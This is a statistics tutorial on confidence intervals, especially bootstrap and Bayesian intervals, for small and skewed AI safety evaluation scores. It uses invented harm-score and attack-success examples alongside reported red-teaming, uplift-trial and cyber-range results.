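# BCa bootstrap intervals for small-sample AI safety evaluation scores

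## What a safety score estimates and what its error bar claims

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or will do it when asked. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, grade what it does, and combine the grades into a score, such as the share of forbidden requests it fulfilled or the average harm in its answers. A different set of similar tasks would have produced a somewhat different score, so careful evaluators report an error bar, a range around the score that indicates how far off it may be by chance.

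The usual error bar extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, where the standard error measures how much the score would vary from one set of tasks to the next. This method comes from a theorem about large samples, but safety evaluations are often small, and their scores tend to be lopsided, with mostly zeros and one or two bad results. Statisticians designed the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap interval to handle some of that lopsidedness. It recomputes the score on thousands of resampled copies of the data. Neither method is much use until the evaluator has decided what the score should estimate.

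Many evaluators report no error bar. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

### Why the samples are small

Good labels are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of around $2 million. They say specialised benchmarks usually have tens to hundreds of examples per task. Even a larger benchmark may have few examples in some categories. FrontierMath has around 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three problems.

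Tests for dangerous capabilities can be smaller still, because the people taking part are specialists. The system card (safety document) that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 describes an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a task. Biologists with PhDs each had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve had the new model's help, ten had an older model's, and a control group of six had only the internet. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on red-teaming by two experts, who played the attacker and tried to get dangerous help out of the model.

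Long agent tasks are another cause of small samples. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy for models to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Twelve runs at that price cost only about $2,000, but the single network they ran on took five months to design, build and secure.

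A large evaluation can also have few tasks of the kind that matters. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do unaided, had 228 tasks in its suite in January 2026. Only 31 of them would take a human expert eight hours or more, and those are the tasks that tell the strongest models apart.

Arawjo found almost no guidance in the statistical literature on error bars for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and his software prints no statistics below 15. Every group in Anthropic's virus trial is below that threshold, as are AISI's runs.

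### Pass or fail, fractions and grades

Scores on single items come in three types. A pass-or-fail score is 1 or 0, for example 1 if an attack worked and 0 if it did not. A bounded continuous score can take any value between two limits, usually 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a long task that an agent completed. A rubric grade is a step on a short scale, often 1 to 5, with a written description for each step. Arawjo treats these three as the common data types in AI evaluation.

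Evaluators choose the type of score, and they can score the same behaviour in more than one way. In April 2026 AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on an easier simulated network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. The model finished the attack in 3 of the 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Its pass-or-fail score is therefore 0.30, and its average fraction of steps completed is about 0.69.

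Rubric grades need more care than the other two, since the gap between grades 0 and 1 may differ in size from the gap between 3 and 4. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a 0-to-4 scale for how much the model helped an expert. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The mean of those grades is 2 and the median is 3.

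### Two small data sets

Two invented data sets make the definitions easier to follow.

**Example A.** Red-teamers try 20 times to get a forbidden behaviour out of a model and succeed once. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is 1/20, or 0.05.

**Example B.** An evaluator sends a model ten harmful prompts and scores the harm in each response from 0 to 1. The scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.17 and their median is 0.1. The response that scored 0.9 accounts for more than half of the total.

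An item is one task, prompt or scenario, and a run is one execution of the model on an item. Example B has ten items with one run each. AISI's Zero Energy test had one item and a dozen runs.

### One score, several targets

The target is the unknown quantity that the score estimates. An estimator is the rule for estimating the target from the data, which in both examples is to take the average. The 0.17 in Example B is an estimate, but we still need to specify its target.

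The average could estimate the model's mean harm score on these ten prompts, over all the responses it might give to them, or its mean harm score over all prompts of this kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues draw this distinction for accuracy scores in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a publication of the US standards agency NIST. They call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The average is a sensible estimate of either quantity, but how uncertain it is depends on which one it estimates.

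The reason lies in what it would mean to do the evaluation again. If the target is the mean over these ten prompts, a repetition sends the same ten prompts and collects fresh responses. If the target is the mean over all such prompts, a repetition starts by drawing ten new prompts, so the luck of the draw comes in as well. The thing that a repetition draws afresh and independently is the sampling unit. In the wider reading of Example B it is the prompt; in the virus trial it would be the participant. (Where many prompts share a source and tend to fail together, the source is the better unit.)

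METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* illustrates how different the two kinds of luck can be. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the same tasks would change the agent's score only on those with mixed results. A new set of tasks might also change the score by including more tasks that the agent always fails.

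The choice of target can change a conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work of Keller and colleagues, compares language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For a release decision, the wider target, generalized accuracy, usually matters more, because users will not limit themselves to the evaluator's prompts. A developer who wants to know whether a patch stopped ten particular attacks has good reason to prefer the narrower target.

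What a score estimates also depends on the settings used in the evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this can be true of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 1, its expected score is the average of those chances, 2/3. At temperature 0, it always gives its likelier answer, so it is right whenever its chance was above one half, and its expected score rises to 3/4. Safeguards are another such setting. AISI switched them off for its Zero Energy runs, so the score of 12 out of 12 is an estimate for the model without them.

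The wider target has a weakness that no formula removes. Miller asks the reader to suppose that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, but usually experts wrote the prompts they could think of, perhaps favouring ones that had worked before. The "prompts of the kind" are then prompts that similar people would write in a similar way. Real attackers may write different ones, and an error bar does not account for that difference.

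### The standard error

Imagine repeating an evaluation many times and writing down the score each time. The standard deviation of those scores is the standard error. An evaluator has only one sample and must estimate the standard error from it. For an average of n independent item scores sᵢ with mean s̄, the formula is

SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

In Example B the squared distances from 0.17 add up to 0.681. Dividing by 10 × 9 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.087, which is about half the estimate. For pass-or-fail scores, a common shortcut is √[s̄(1 − s̄)/n], which gives about 0.049 in Example A.

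Miller splits the score on an item into two parts, sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. Here xᵢ is the model's average score on item i over many runs, and εᵢ is the luck of one run. If σᵢ² is the variance of that luck on item i, the variance of the mean score is

Var(s̄) = [ Var(x) + E(σᵢ²) ] / n

where Var(x) is the variance between items and E(σᵢ²) the average variance within them. With K independent runs per item, the within-item part shrinks to E(σᵢ²)/K and the between-item part stays as it was.

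Miller works through a case with pass-or-fail scores in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The between-item variance is then 1/12 and the average within-item variance is 1/6. Suppose the evaluator runs each of n items six times, as METR does. For the wider target, "all tasks of the kind", the variance of the score is (1/12 + 1/36)/n, or 1/(9n). For the narrow target, "these tasks only", the items are fixed, so only the within-item part counts and the variance is 1/(36n). The narrow standard error is therefore half the wider one on identical data. More runs per item would push the narrow standard error towards zero but could never bring the wider one below √(1/(12n)), a limit that only more items can lower.

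The 0.087 from Example B is a standard error for the wider target, because the sum includes differences between prompts. It would generally be too large for the ten prompts alone, a problem NIST reports in evaluations that apply the simple formula to benchmark accuracy. One run per prompt does not provide enough data to calculate the correct standard error for those ten prompts.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

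A confidence interval is a range computed by a rule whose ranges should contain the target in a stated share of repeated samples, typically 95%. The actual share is called the coverage. If a rule for 95% intervals has 80% coverage, its intervals miss the target 20% of the time instead of 5%, four times as often as stated.

Coverage is a property of the rule used to construct intervals, not of any single interval. Bowyer and colleagues describe it as a common misreading to say that the target has a 95% chance of lying inside one finished interval. That statement requires a Bayesian credible interval, which starts from an assumption about which values of the target were plausible before the data were seen.

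Researchers can't check coverage on a real evaluation because the true value is unknown, so they use simulations in which they set it themselves. For each experiment, Bowyer and colleagues picked 100 true success rates and, for each rate, generated 200 artificial data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They counted how often each rule's interval contained the true rate.

A simulation of this kind tests an interval rule under one definition of a repeated sample. An interval for the Zero Energy runs can have perfect coverage for the model's success rate on that network and still give no information about its success rate on another network.

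### Skewness

Skewness measures how lopsided a set of numbers is. It is the average of the cubed differences between each number and the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A symmetric set has a skewness of 0, and a long tail of high values makes the skewness positive. Example B has a skewness of about 2.1, and the response that scored 0.9 contributes nearly all of it. The other nine scores on their own have a skewness of about 0.9.

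That one response also raises the mean from 0.089 to 0.17 and the standard error from 0.035 to 0.087. If one in ten of all such prompts draws a response that bad, a fresh sample of ten prompts would include none of them with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In roughly a third of repetitions, the evaluator would therefore see a low harm score with a small standard error, and the score would look most precise in the samples where it was too low.

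## How the normal-theory interval fails on few, skewed or bounded scores

Miller argues for the usual error bar of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The central limit theorem justifies it for any score with a finite variance, as long as there are many questions. He considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, and suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score.

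Following his advice also avoids a common mistake. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the pass-or-fail shortcut for the standard error on every score, including fractional ones. In Example B, that shortcut gives a standard error of 0.119 instead of 0.087 because it treats every score as 0 or 1, and such scores have the largest spread possible for scores between 0 and 1 with the same mean.

### Where the interval comes from

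Take n independent scores from one distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ². According to the central limit theorem, the distribution of √n(s̄ − μ) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² as n grows, whatever the shape of the original distribution. Dividing by σ gives the standard normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability between −1.96 and 1.96. So for large n,

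P( −1.96 ≤ (s̄ − μ)/(σ/√n) ≤ 1.96 ) ≈ 0.95

Solving the two inequalities for μ puts the unknown mean in the middle:

P( s̄ − 1.96σ/√n ≤ μ ≤ s̄ + 1.96σ/√n ) ≈ 0.95

The evaluator doesn't know σ, so the last step replaces σ/√n with the standard error (SE) estimated from the data. Slutsky's theorem justifies this for large samples, because the estimated standard deviation converges to σ as n grows. The result is the normal-theory interval, s̄ ± 1.96 SE.

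Both approximations are unreliable in small samples. The mean of ten skewed scores may be far from normally distributed, and a standard error estimated from ten scores may be far from the true one. Neither theorem gives a sample size above which these errors are negligible.

In Example A, with one success in 20 attempts, the interval is 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.049, or −0.046 to 0.146. In Example B, with ten harm scores, it is 0.17 ± 1.96 × 0.087, or about 0.00 to 0.34.

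### Limits outside the scale

An attack success rate can't be negative, but the lower limit in Example A is. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the position paper behind the coverage simulations described earlier, give the condition for this (CLT is the central limit theorem). With pass-or-fail scores, a limit leaves the scale when the success rate or the failure rate is above zero but below

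1 / (1 + n/1.96²)

For 20 attempts the threshold is 0.161, so one, two or three successes give a negative lower limit. The same counts give a negative lower limit for any n from 14 upwards, even 10,000. When the harm is rare, the quality of the approximation depends on how many successes the red-teamers got, and a large number of attempts can be falsely reassuring.

An evaluator can cut the interval off at zero and report 0 to 0.146, but the upper limit is still too low. If the true success rate were 0.20, twenty attempts would produce one success or none about 7% of the time. The normal-theory interval excludes 0.20, even though a 95% interval that allows 2.5% for misses on each side should exclude a high rate only if that rate would produce so few successes less than 2.5% of the time.

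### Zero width when every result agrees

If every run succeeds or every run fails, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. AISI's 12 successes in 12 runs on the Zero Energy network would give an interval from 100% to 100%. But a model with a true success rate of 80% on that network would succeed in all 12 runs about 7% of the time.

The same fault reduces coverage for rare harms. If the true attack success rate is 5% and red-teamers make 20 attempts, they get no successes 36% of the time. The interval is then the single point 0, which excludes the true rate. The interval also excludes the true rate when there are five or more successes, but that almost never happens. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time.

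Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for a 20-question test in which models spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter, and for a 15-question mathematics competition. Some normal-theory intervals extended below 0 or above 1, and others had zero width. The Wilson and exact intervals for pass-or-fail scores avoid both problems.

### The estimated standard error: z against t

The multiplier 1.96 would be right if the evaluator knew the true standard error and the sample mean were normally distributed. But an estimated standard error is too small in some samples and too large in others, and the extra misses when it is too small outnumber the misses avoided when it is too large.

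Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calculated the effect for normally distributed data. His interval estimates the variance by dividing the sum of squares by n instead of n − 1, which makes it slightly narrower still. The last column of the table has the multipliers from Student's t distribution, which corrects for estimating the standard error.

| Items | Misses on each side using 1.96 (should be 2.5%) | t multiplier |
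|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 3.6% | 2.09 |
| 40 | 3.0% | 2.02 |
| 80 | 2.8% | 1.99 |

With ten items the total miss rate is 9.6%, almost twice the stated 5%. The t interval uses a larger multiplier and has exactly 95% coverage when the scores are normal. For Example B it is 0.17 ± 2.26 × 0.087, or −0.03 to 0.37. When all the scores are equal, the standard error is zero, so the t interval still has zero width.

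The t interval's exactness depends on the sample mean and variance being independent, which is a special property of normal data. Pass-or-fail scores lack this property because their mean, s̄, determines their variance, s̄(1 − s̄). Bowyer and colleagues tried t intervals for the difference between two models' success rates. Coverage improved, but in the smallest samples the intervals were more than 1 wide on a scale from −1 to 1.

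### Skewness

The mean and variance of harm scores depend on each other in a particular direction, as Example B shows. Suppose its ten scores describe the whole population of prompts, so that one prompt in ten gets a response scoring 0.9, four in ten get a 0, and so on. The true mean harm is then 0.17. Suppose also that many evaluators each draw a fresh sample of ten.

The 35% who draw no 0.9 get a low mean and a small standard error. Their upper limit is typically about 0.089 + 1.96 × 0.031, or 0.15, which is below the true mean.

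Evaluators who draw two or three 0.9s get a mean that is too high, but these scores also raise the standard error above 0.11, which makes the interval wide enough to include 0.17.

Nearly all the misses therefore fall on one side. Across all possible samples of ten from this population, about 24% of the intervals lie entirely below the true mean and fewer than 1% lie entirely above it, so coverage is about 76%. Using the t multiplier instead lowers the 24% only to about 21%.

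The upper limit is too low, which is the worse error for a safety evaluation because an evaluator deciding whether to release a model wants to know how bad the average harm could plausibly be. Hesterberg points out that almost all statistical findings are one-sided in practice, so having too few misses on one side doesn't make up for having too many on the other.

He also warns against the intuitive response to one very high score, which is to discount it and extend the interval downwards. Such a score is evidence that the population has a long upper tail, and a sample may contain too little of that tail, so a good interval has to reach further up. In one of his mildly skewed examples, the normal-theory 90% interval extends 1.64 standard errors in each direction, while a correct one would extend 1.13 down and 2.75 up.

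#### How slowly the error fades

The correlation between the mean and the standard deviation does not weaken as the sample grows. What shrinks is its effect on the interval, at the rate 1/√n. With 1.96 filled in, Hesterberg's large-sample approximation gives these miss rates, where γ is the skewness of the scores:

share of intervals entirely below the target ≈ 0.025 + 0.085γ/√n

share of intervals entirely above the target ≈ 0.025 − 0.085γ/√n

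With ten items and the skewness of Example B, the approximation breaks down because it gives a negative share of intervals above the true value. With 100 items, it puts 4.3% of intervals entirely below the true value and 0.7% entirely above it. These add up to 5%, so a check of overall coverage would find almost nothing wrong, even though the upper limit fails far more often than it should.

Halving the excess error rate on one side takes four times as many items. Hesterberg worked on a dispute about telephone repair times in which one group had 1,664 observations, and a t interval for that group's mean still fell too low 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. For data from an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, he estimates that it takes about 5,000 observations to bring the error rate on each side between 2.25% and 2.75%.

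Overall coverage recovers faster because the two one-sided errors mostly cancel. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals*, gives the leading term of what remains for the normal-theory interval (again with n as the divisor in the variance):

coverage − 0.95 ≈ (2/n) × 0.058 × (0.14κ − 2.12γ² − 3.35)

Here κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, which is 0 for normal data. The formula for the t interval is the same but omits the −3.35, which represents the coverage lost by estimating the standard error, because the t multiplier corrects for that loss. The skewness term, −2.12γ², is the same in both. Example B has a γ of 2.1 and a κ of 3.2, so for 100 such items the formula predicts coverage of 93.6% with 1.96 and 94.0% with t.

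The t interval does worse on small samples. In simulations reported in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025), the nominal 95% t interval covered the true mean in 90.0% of samples of ten observations from a skewed exponential distribution. It did well on symmetric data, including data with heavy tails, which suggests that skewness harms its coverage more than extreme values alone.

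#### A correction for skewness

Hesterberg gives a t interval with a skewness adjustment:

s̄ + SE × [ k(1 + 2t²) ± t ], where k = γ/(6√n)

The first term in the brackets moves the whole interval towards the long tail. For Example B, the ordinary t interval is −0.03 to 0.37. Using his estimate of the skewness shifts it to 0.06 to 0.46, which raises the upper limit by about a quarter.

The adjustment is weak because it relies on skewness estimated from the same ten scores, and in Example B one response supplies nearly all of that skewness. The 35% of evaluators who drew no severe response most need the correction, but their samples are only mildly skewed.

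### Tests on simulated evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues measured how much these faults matter for language-model benchmarks. They simulated 80,000 data sets for each setting, with 3 to 100 items per data set. The simplest setting has independent pass-or-fail items and true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the others have a more complicated structure. The team compared the normal-theory interval with Bayesian intervals and the percentile bootstrap at stated levels from 80% to 99.5%. The percentile bootstrap recomputes the score on resampled copies of the data and, for a 95% interval, takes the middle 95% of the results.

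| Setting | Target | Results in small samples |
|---|---|---|
| One model, independent items | Success rate | Normal-theory and bootstrap intervals cover too little; Bayesian and Wilson intervals come close to the stated level |
| One model, items in related groups | Success rate across groups | Only a Bayesian model that includes the groups has the right coverage |
| Two models, compared as independent samples | Difference or odds ratio | Normal-theory intervals for the difference fall far short; Bayesian intervals do well for both targets |
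| Two models, same items | Difference | Every non-Bayesian interval falls well short |
| One classifier | F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms | Bootstrap intervals cover too little; Bayesian intervals come close |

In the simplest setting, nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem had 92.5% coverage with 100 items. They missed the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, even with more items than many safety evaluations can obtain. The percentile bootstrap also fell well below the stated level. Each bootstrap interval used 10,000 resamples, so too few resamples can't explain the low coverage. Five repetitions with different random seeds changed coverage by only about 0.001.

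#### The Bayesian proposal

Their suggested replacement for a single success rate treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before any data are seen. After S successes in n attempts, the plausible rates follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. In Example A, the distribution is Beta(2, 20) and the interval is 0.012 to 0.238. This interval stays between 0 and 1, and its upper limit is well above the normal-theory interval's 0.146. An interval of this kind always has some width, even when every attempt fails.

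No such formula is available for grouped or paired items, so the paper uses importance sampling. This method draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior (the distribution assumed before seeing the data), weights each by how well it accounts for the observed results, and takes percentiles of the weighted set. The slowest of these calculations took about a fifth of a second.

The main comparison gives the Bayesian intervals an advantage, though, because the simulation drew its true success rates from the same uniform distribution that those intervals assume, which guarantees them the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates from other distributions and with rates fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. When the assumed distribution was wrong, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small samples, but the excess width shrank fairly quickly as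 the sample grew. Their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal-theory intervals, and in a safety evaluation an interval that is too wide is a less serious problem than one that is too narrow.

In Arawjo's simulations, a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same items deteriorated beyond about 125 items. An older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage, controlled false positives better and ran much faster.

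The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues also leave out harm scores like those in Example B, because they score every item as pass or fail. Arawjo's simulations include continuous scores and grades from 1 to 5, some of them sampled from real benchmark results. He agrees with the others about the bootstrap. Its intervals were overconfident in nearly every case below 100 items, and he strongly advises against using them at that size.

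### How many items are enough

Much of the apparent disagreement with Miller is about sample size. His examples include MATH, with 5,000 questions, and a multilingual arithmetic test with 2,500, but also a coding test with 164. Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal-theory intervals work well with thousands of examples. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to compute, do no worse in large samples and do much better in small ones, so an evaluator gains little by first deciding whether the sample is large enough. They decline to name a threshold because it would depend on the data.

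Much of that dependence comes from skewness, but the familiar rule that 30 observations are enough doesn't account for it. Owen cites a rule by Boos and Hughes-Oliver that n should be at least (5.66γ)², where γ is the skewness, for a nominal 95% t interval to have at least 94% coverage. For Example B, that means about 140 items.

For pass-or-fail scores with success rate p, the skewness is (1 − 2p)/√[p(1 − p)], which is small when p is near 0.5 and grows in size without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The rule therefore requires about 25 items at a success rate of 30%, about 550 at 5% and about 3,100 at 1%. A few dozen tasks might be enough to measure a capability that a model shows about a third of the time, but measuring a rare safety failure requires thousands of prompts.

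No formula can fix this problem for every distribution. Owen describes a theorem by Bahadur and Savage that rules out any useful interval for the mean with guaranteed coverage across a sufficiently broad class of distributions, because a tiny chance of an enormous value can move the mean a long way without showing up in the data. The theorem does not apply to scores between 0 and 1, since no single value can be enormous. For these scores, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with at least 95% coverage however skewed they are, provided the items are independent. For Example B, that interval runs from 0 to 0.60 after cutting off the part below zero.

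## Resampling the data and the percentile interval

Hoeffding's interval for Example B is wide because it uses little about the scores beyond their mean and the limits of the scale. The bootstrap instead treats the ten observed scores as a full description of the population they came from. Efron proposed it in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979) as a general way to estimate how much a statistic varies from sample to sample when the data's distribution is unknown.

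### The sample as a stand-in for the population

If an evaluator could draw unlimited fresh prompts, she could measure the uncertainty in a score directly, by repeating the evaluation thousands of times and looking at how far the scores spread. Since she has only one sample, the bootstrap instead repeats the evaluation on an estimate of the population.

The bootstrap follows what Hesterberg calls the plug-in principle, which is to substitute an estimate for something unknown. The usual standard error formula does the same when it replaces the unknown σ with an estimate from the data. The bootstrap replaces the whole unknown distribution, usually with one that gives each of the n observed scores probability 1/n. For Example B, 40% of prompts in this estimated population score 0, 30% score 0.1, and 10% each score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

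The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n scores at random from the n observed scores, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Compute the statistic (here the mean) on this resample. The result is one bootstrap replicate.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times, say 10,000.
4. Take the standard deviation of the replicates as the bootstrap standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the 95% percentile interval.

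Each score has to be put back before the next draw, because otherwise every resample would be the same ten scores in a different order, with the same mean. When scores are put back, a resample of Example B leaves out the 0.9 about 35% of the time and includes it at least twice about 26% of the time. Each extra copy raises the mean by about 0.08.

Step 1 should imitate the way the data arose, so the thing to redraw is the sampling unit. Resampling the prompts in Example B gives an error bar for the wider target. (If prompts come in related groups, the evaluator has to redraw whole groups.)

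The replicates centre on the estimate, 0.17, and not on the unknown mean harm, so averaging them would not improve the estimate. The resamples only measure the accuracy of the original estimate, which is Hesterberg's answer to some people's concern that the bootstrap seems to create data out of nothing. The standard error formula also uses the data twice, once for the mean and once for its error.

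### Simulation error and sampling error

The 10,000 random resamples are a convenient way to approximate the bootstrap distribution, which is fixed by the data. For small samples, one can compute the distribution exactly. Ten scores have 10¹⁰ possible resamples, but the ties in Example B reduce these to 1,001 distinct combinations. Adding up their probabilities gives an exact percentile interval of 0.04 to 0.35.

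A simulation only approximates the exact bootstrap distribution. In the exact distribution, 2.55% of replicates are 0.04 or lower, barely more than the required 2.5%. More than a third of simulations with 10,000 replicates would therefore put the lower limit at 0.05 instead of 0.04. Using more replicates reduces this simulation error.

DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, use about 2,000 replicates for an interval, ten times as many as they think a standard error needs. Hesterberg asks for more. He wants a 95% chance that the simulated tail area is within a tenth of the intended 2.5%, which for B replicates means

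1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / B) ≤ 0.0025

and so B must be about 15,000. For routine work he recommends 10,000. The older, smaller numbers date from slower computers, and they tolerated simulation noise as long as it was small beside the luck of the original sample. Hesterberg objects that two people analysing the same data should not get noticeably different answers. Too few replicates do little harm to coverage, because limits that are too wide in one simulation and too narrow in the next roughly balance out, but the reported limits then depend partly on the random seed.

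Sampling error comes from the original data, so adding more bootstrap replicates doesn't reduce it. Efron and Gong (1983), in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*, measured both sampling error and the error from using a finite number of replicates, for a correlation estimated from 14 pairs of numbers. The true standard error was 0.218. The bootstrap estimate was typically off by 0.067 with 128 replicates and by 0.064 with 512, and it would still have been off by 0.063 with infinitely many.

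The consequences can be worse for harm scores. If an evaluator's ten prompts happen to include no severe response, none of her resamples will include one either, and the interval will be short and low however many resamples she draws. Hesterberg notes that the bootstrap fails completely for the maximum of a sample. In Example B, the highest score in a resample is exactly 0.9 about 65% of the time and can never be higher, so the replicates can't be used to estimate how bad the worst response to a new prompt might be.

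### When the percentile interval is right

Using the middle 95% of the replicates as a confidence interval needs justification, because the replicates vary around the estimate and the interval has to capture the target. The justification relies on a change of scale.

Write θ for the target, θ̂ for the estimate and θ̂* for a replicate. Suppose there is some increasing function m, such as a logarithm, for which the error m(θ̂) − m(θ) has a distribution that is symmetric about zero and the same whatever the value of θ. Let w be the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. Then

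P( m(θ̂) − w ≤ m(θ) ≤ m(θ̂) + w ) = 0.95

so m(θ̂) ± w is a correct interval on the new scale. In the bootstrap, θ̂ plays the part of the target. Since the error distribution is the same for every target, m(θ̂*) − m(θ̂) has it too, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of m(θ̂*) are m(θ̂) − w and m(θ̂) + w. These are the limits we wanted. An increasing function keeps numbers in the same order, so converting back to the original scale turns them into the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of θ̂* itself.

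The evaluator does not need to know m, as long as such a function exists, at least approximately. This also means that percentile intervals agree across scales. Hesterberg gives the example of a disease rate of 55 in 3,338 people with high blood pressure and 21 in 2,676 people with low blood pressure, a ratio of about 2.1. The percentile interval for the ratio is 1.31 to 3.70, and the interval for the logarithm of the ratio converts back to the same limits. An interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on either side of the estimate is 0.89 to 3.31 on the original scale, but 1.25 to 3.51 when computed on the log scale and converted back. Only the first includes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups. An analyst using standard-error intervals to compare two models' attack success rates could therefore choose the scale that gave the conclusion she wanted.

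If the errors are symmetric on some scale, about half of the replicates should fall below the estimate, so a share far from half is a warning sign. Efron and Gong bootstrapped the correlation between admission-test scores and college grades at 15 American law schools, which was 0.776. Only 433 of 1,000 replicates fell below the estimate. This suggests that the sample correlation tends to be too high, so a good interval should sit lower than the percentile interval. The 68% percentile interval was 0.65 to 0.91, while an interval based on the theory for normal data was 0.62 to 0.87. Efron and Gong called the early theory of these intervals "highly speculative, though encouraging" and warned that they sometimes perform poorly.

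### The basic interval

A statistician deriving a bootstrap interval from scratch would probably arrive at a different one. If the replicates vary around the estimate as the estimate varies around the target, then θ̂* − θ̂ has the same distribution as θ̂ − θ. Let q₁ and q₂ be the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the replicates. Solving for θ gives

2θ̂ − q₂ ≤ θ ≤ 2θ̂ − q₁

The basic interval, also called the reverse percentile interval, is the percentile interval reflected about the estimate, so it extends as far above the estimate as the percentile interval extends below it. For Example B it runs from −0.01 to 0.30. Its lower limit is below the lowest possible score. Its upper limit is lower than the normal-theory interval's 0.34, but it should be higher because of the long upper tail.

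The basic interval is flawed because it assumes that errors have the same distribution whatever the true value being estimated. When scores are skewed, a population with a higher mean usually has a larger spread. Hesterberg considers it useful for teaching but advises against using it in practice.

Reflecting the percentile interval around the estimate does work when the estimate has a simple bias. Hesterberg gives the example of an estimate that is normally distributed but too high by 0.2 standard errors on average. A correct 90% interval extends 1.84 standard errors below the estimate and 1.44 above. The bootstrap replicates have the same bias relative to the estimate, so the percentile interval extends 1.44 below and 1.84 above. Reflection swaps these two distances, which gives the correct interval.

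In his mildly skewed example, the correct interval extends 1.13 below the estimate and 2.75 above it. The percentile interval extends 1.43 below and 1.81 above, almost exactly as in the biased case. Its longer side was the wrong one in that case, but here it is the correct one and is still too short. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the shape of the replicates alone which situation she is in. BCa intervals address this by estimating two more numbers, one for bias and one for how the spread changes with the target.

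### A third of the correction for skewness

In large samples the percentile interval for a mean is approximately

s̄ + SE × [ k(z² − 1) ± z ], where z = 1.96 and k = γ/(6√n)

The percentile interval is shifted by k(z² − 1), and Hesterberg's skewness-adjusted t interval by k(1 + 2t²). With 1.96 for both z and t, the shifts are 2.84k and 8.68k, so the percentile interval makes about a third of the correction. This is still better than the ordinary t interval, which makes none. For the 1,664 telephone repair times, the percentile interval fell too low about 3.2% of the time, against 3.5% for the t interval. With exponential data, the percentile interval needs about 2,400 observations for its error rate on each side to be between 2.25% and 2.75%, roughly half as many as the t interval needs.

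Efron and Gong considered this asymmetry much more important than the choice between normal and t multipliers, because it shrinks as 1/√n while the effect of the multiplier shrinks faster, as 1/n. But with ten or twenty items both effects are large, and the percentile interval gets the multiplier effect wrong.

### Too narrow in small samples

The ten scores in Example B have an average squared distance of 0.0681 from their own mean. The usual variance estimate divides the sum of squares by 9 instead of 10, because scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The bootstrap treats the ten scores as the whole population, so it divides by 10. Its standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which for ten items is √(9/10), or 0.949, and comes out as 0.083 instead of 0.087.

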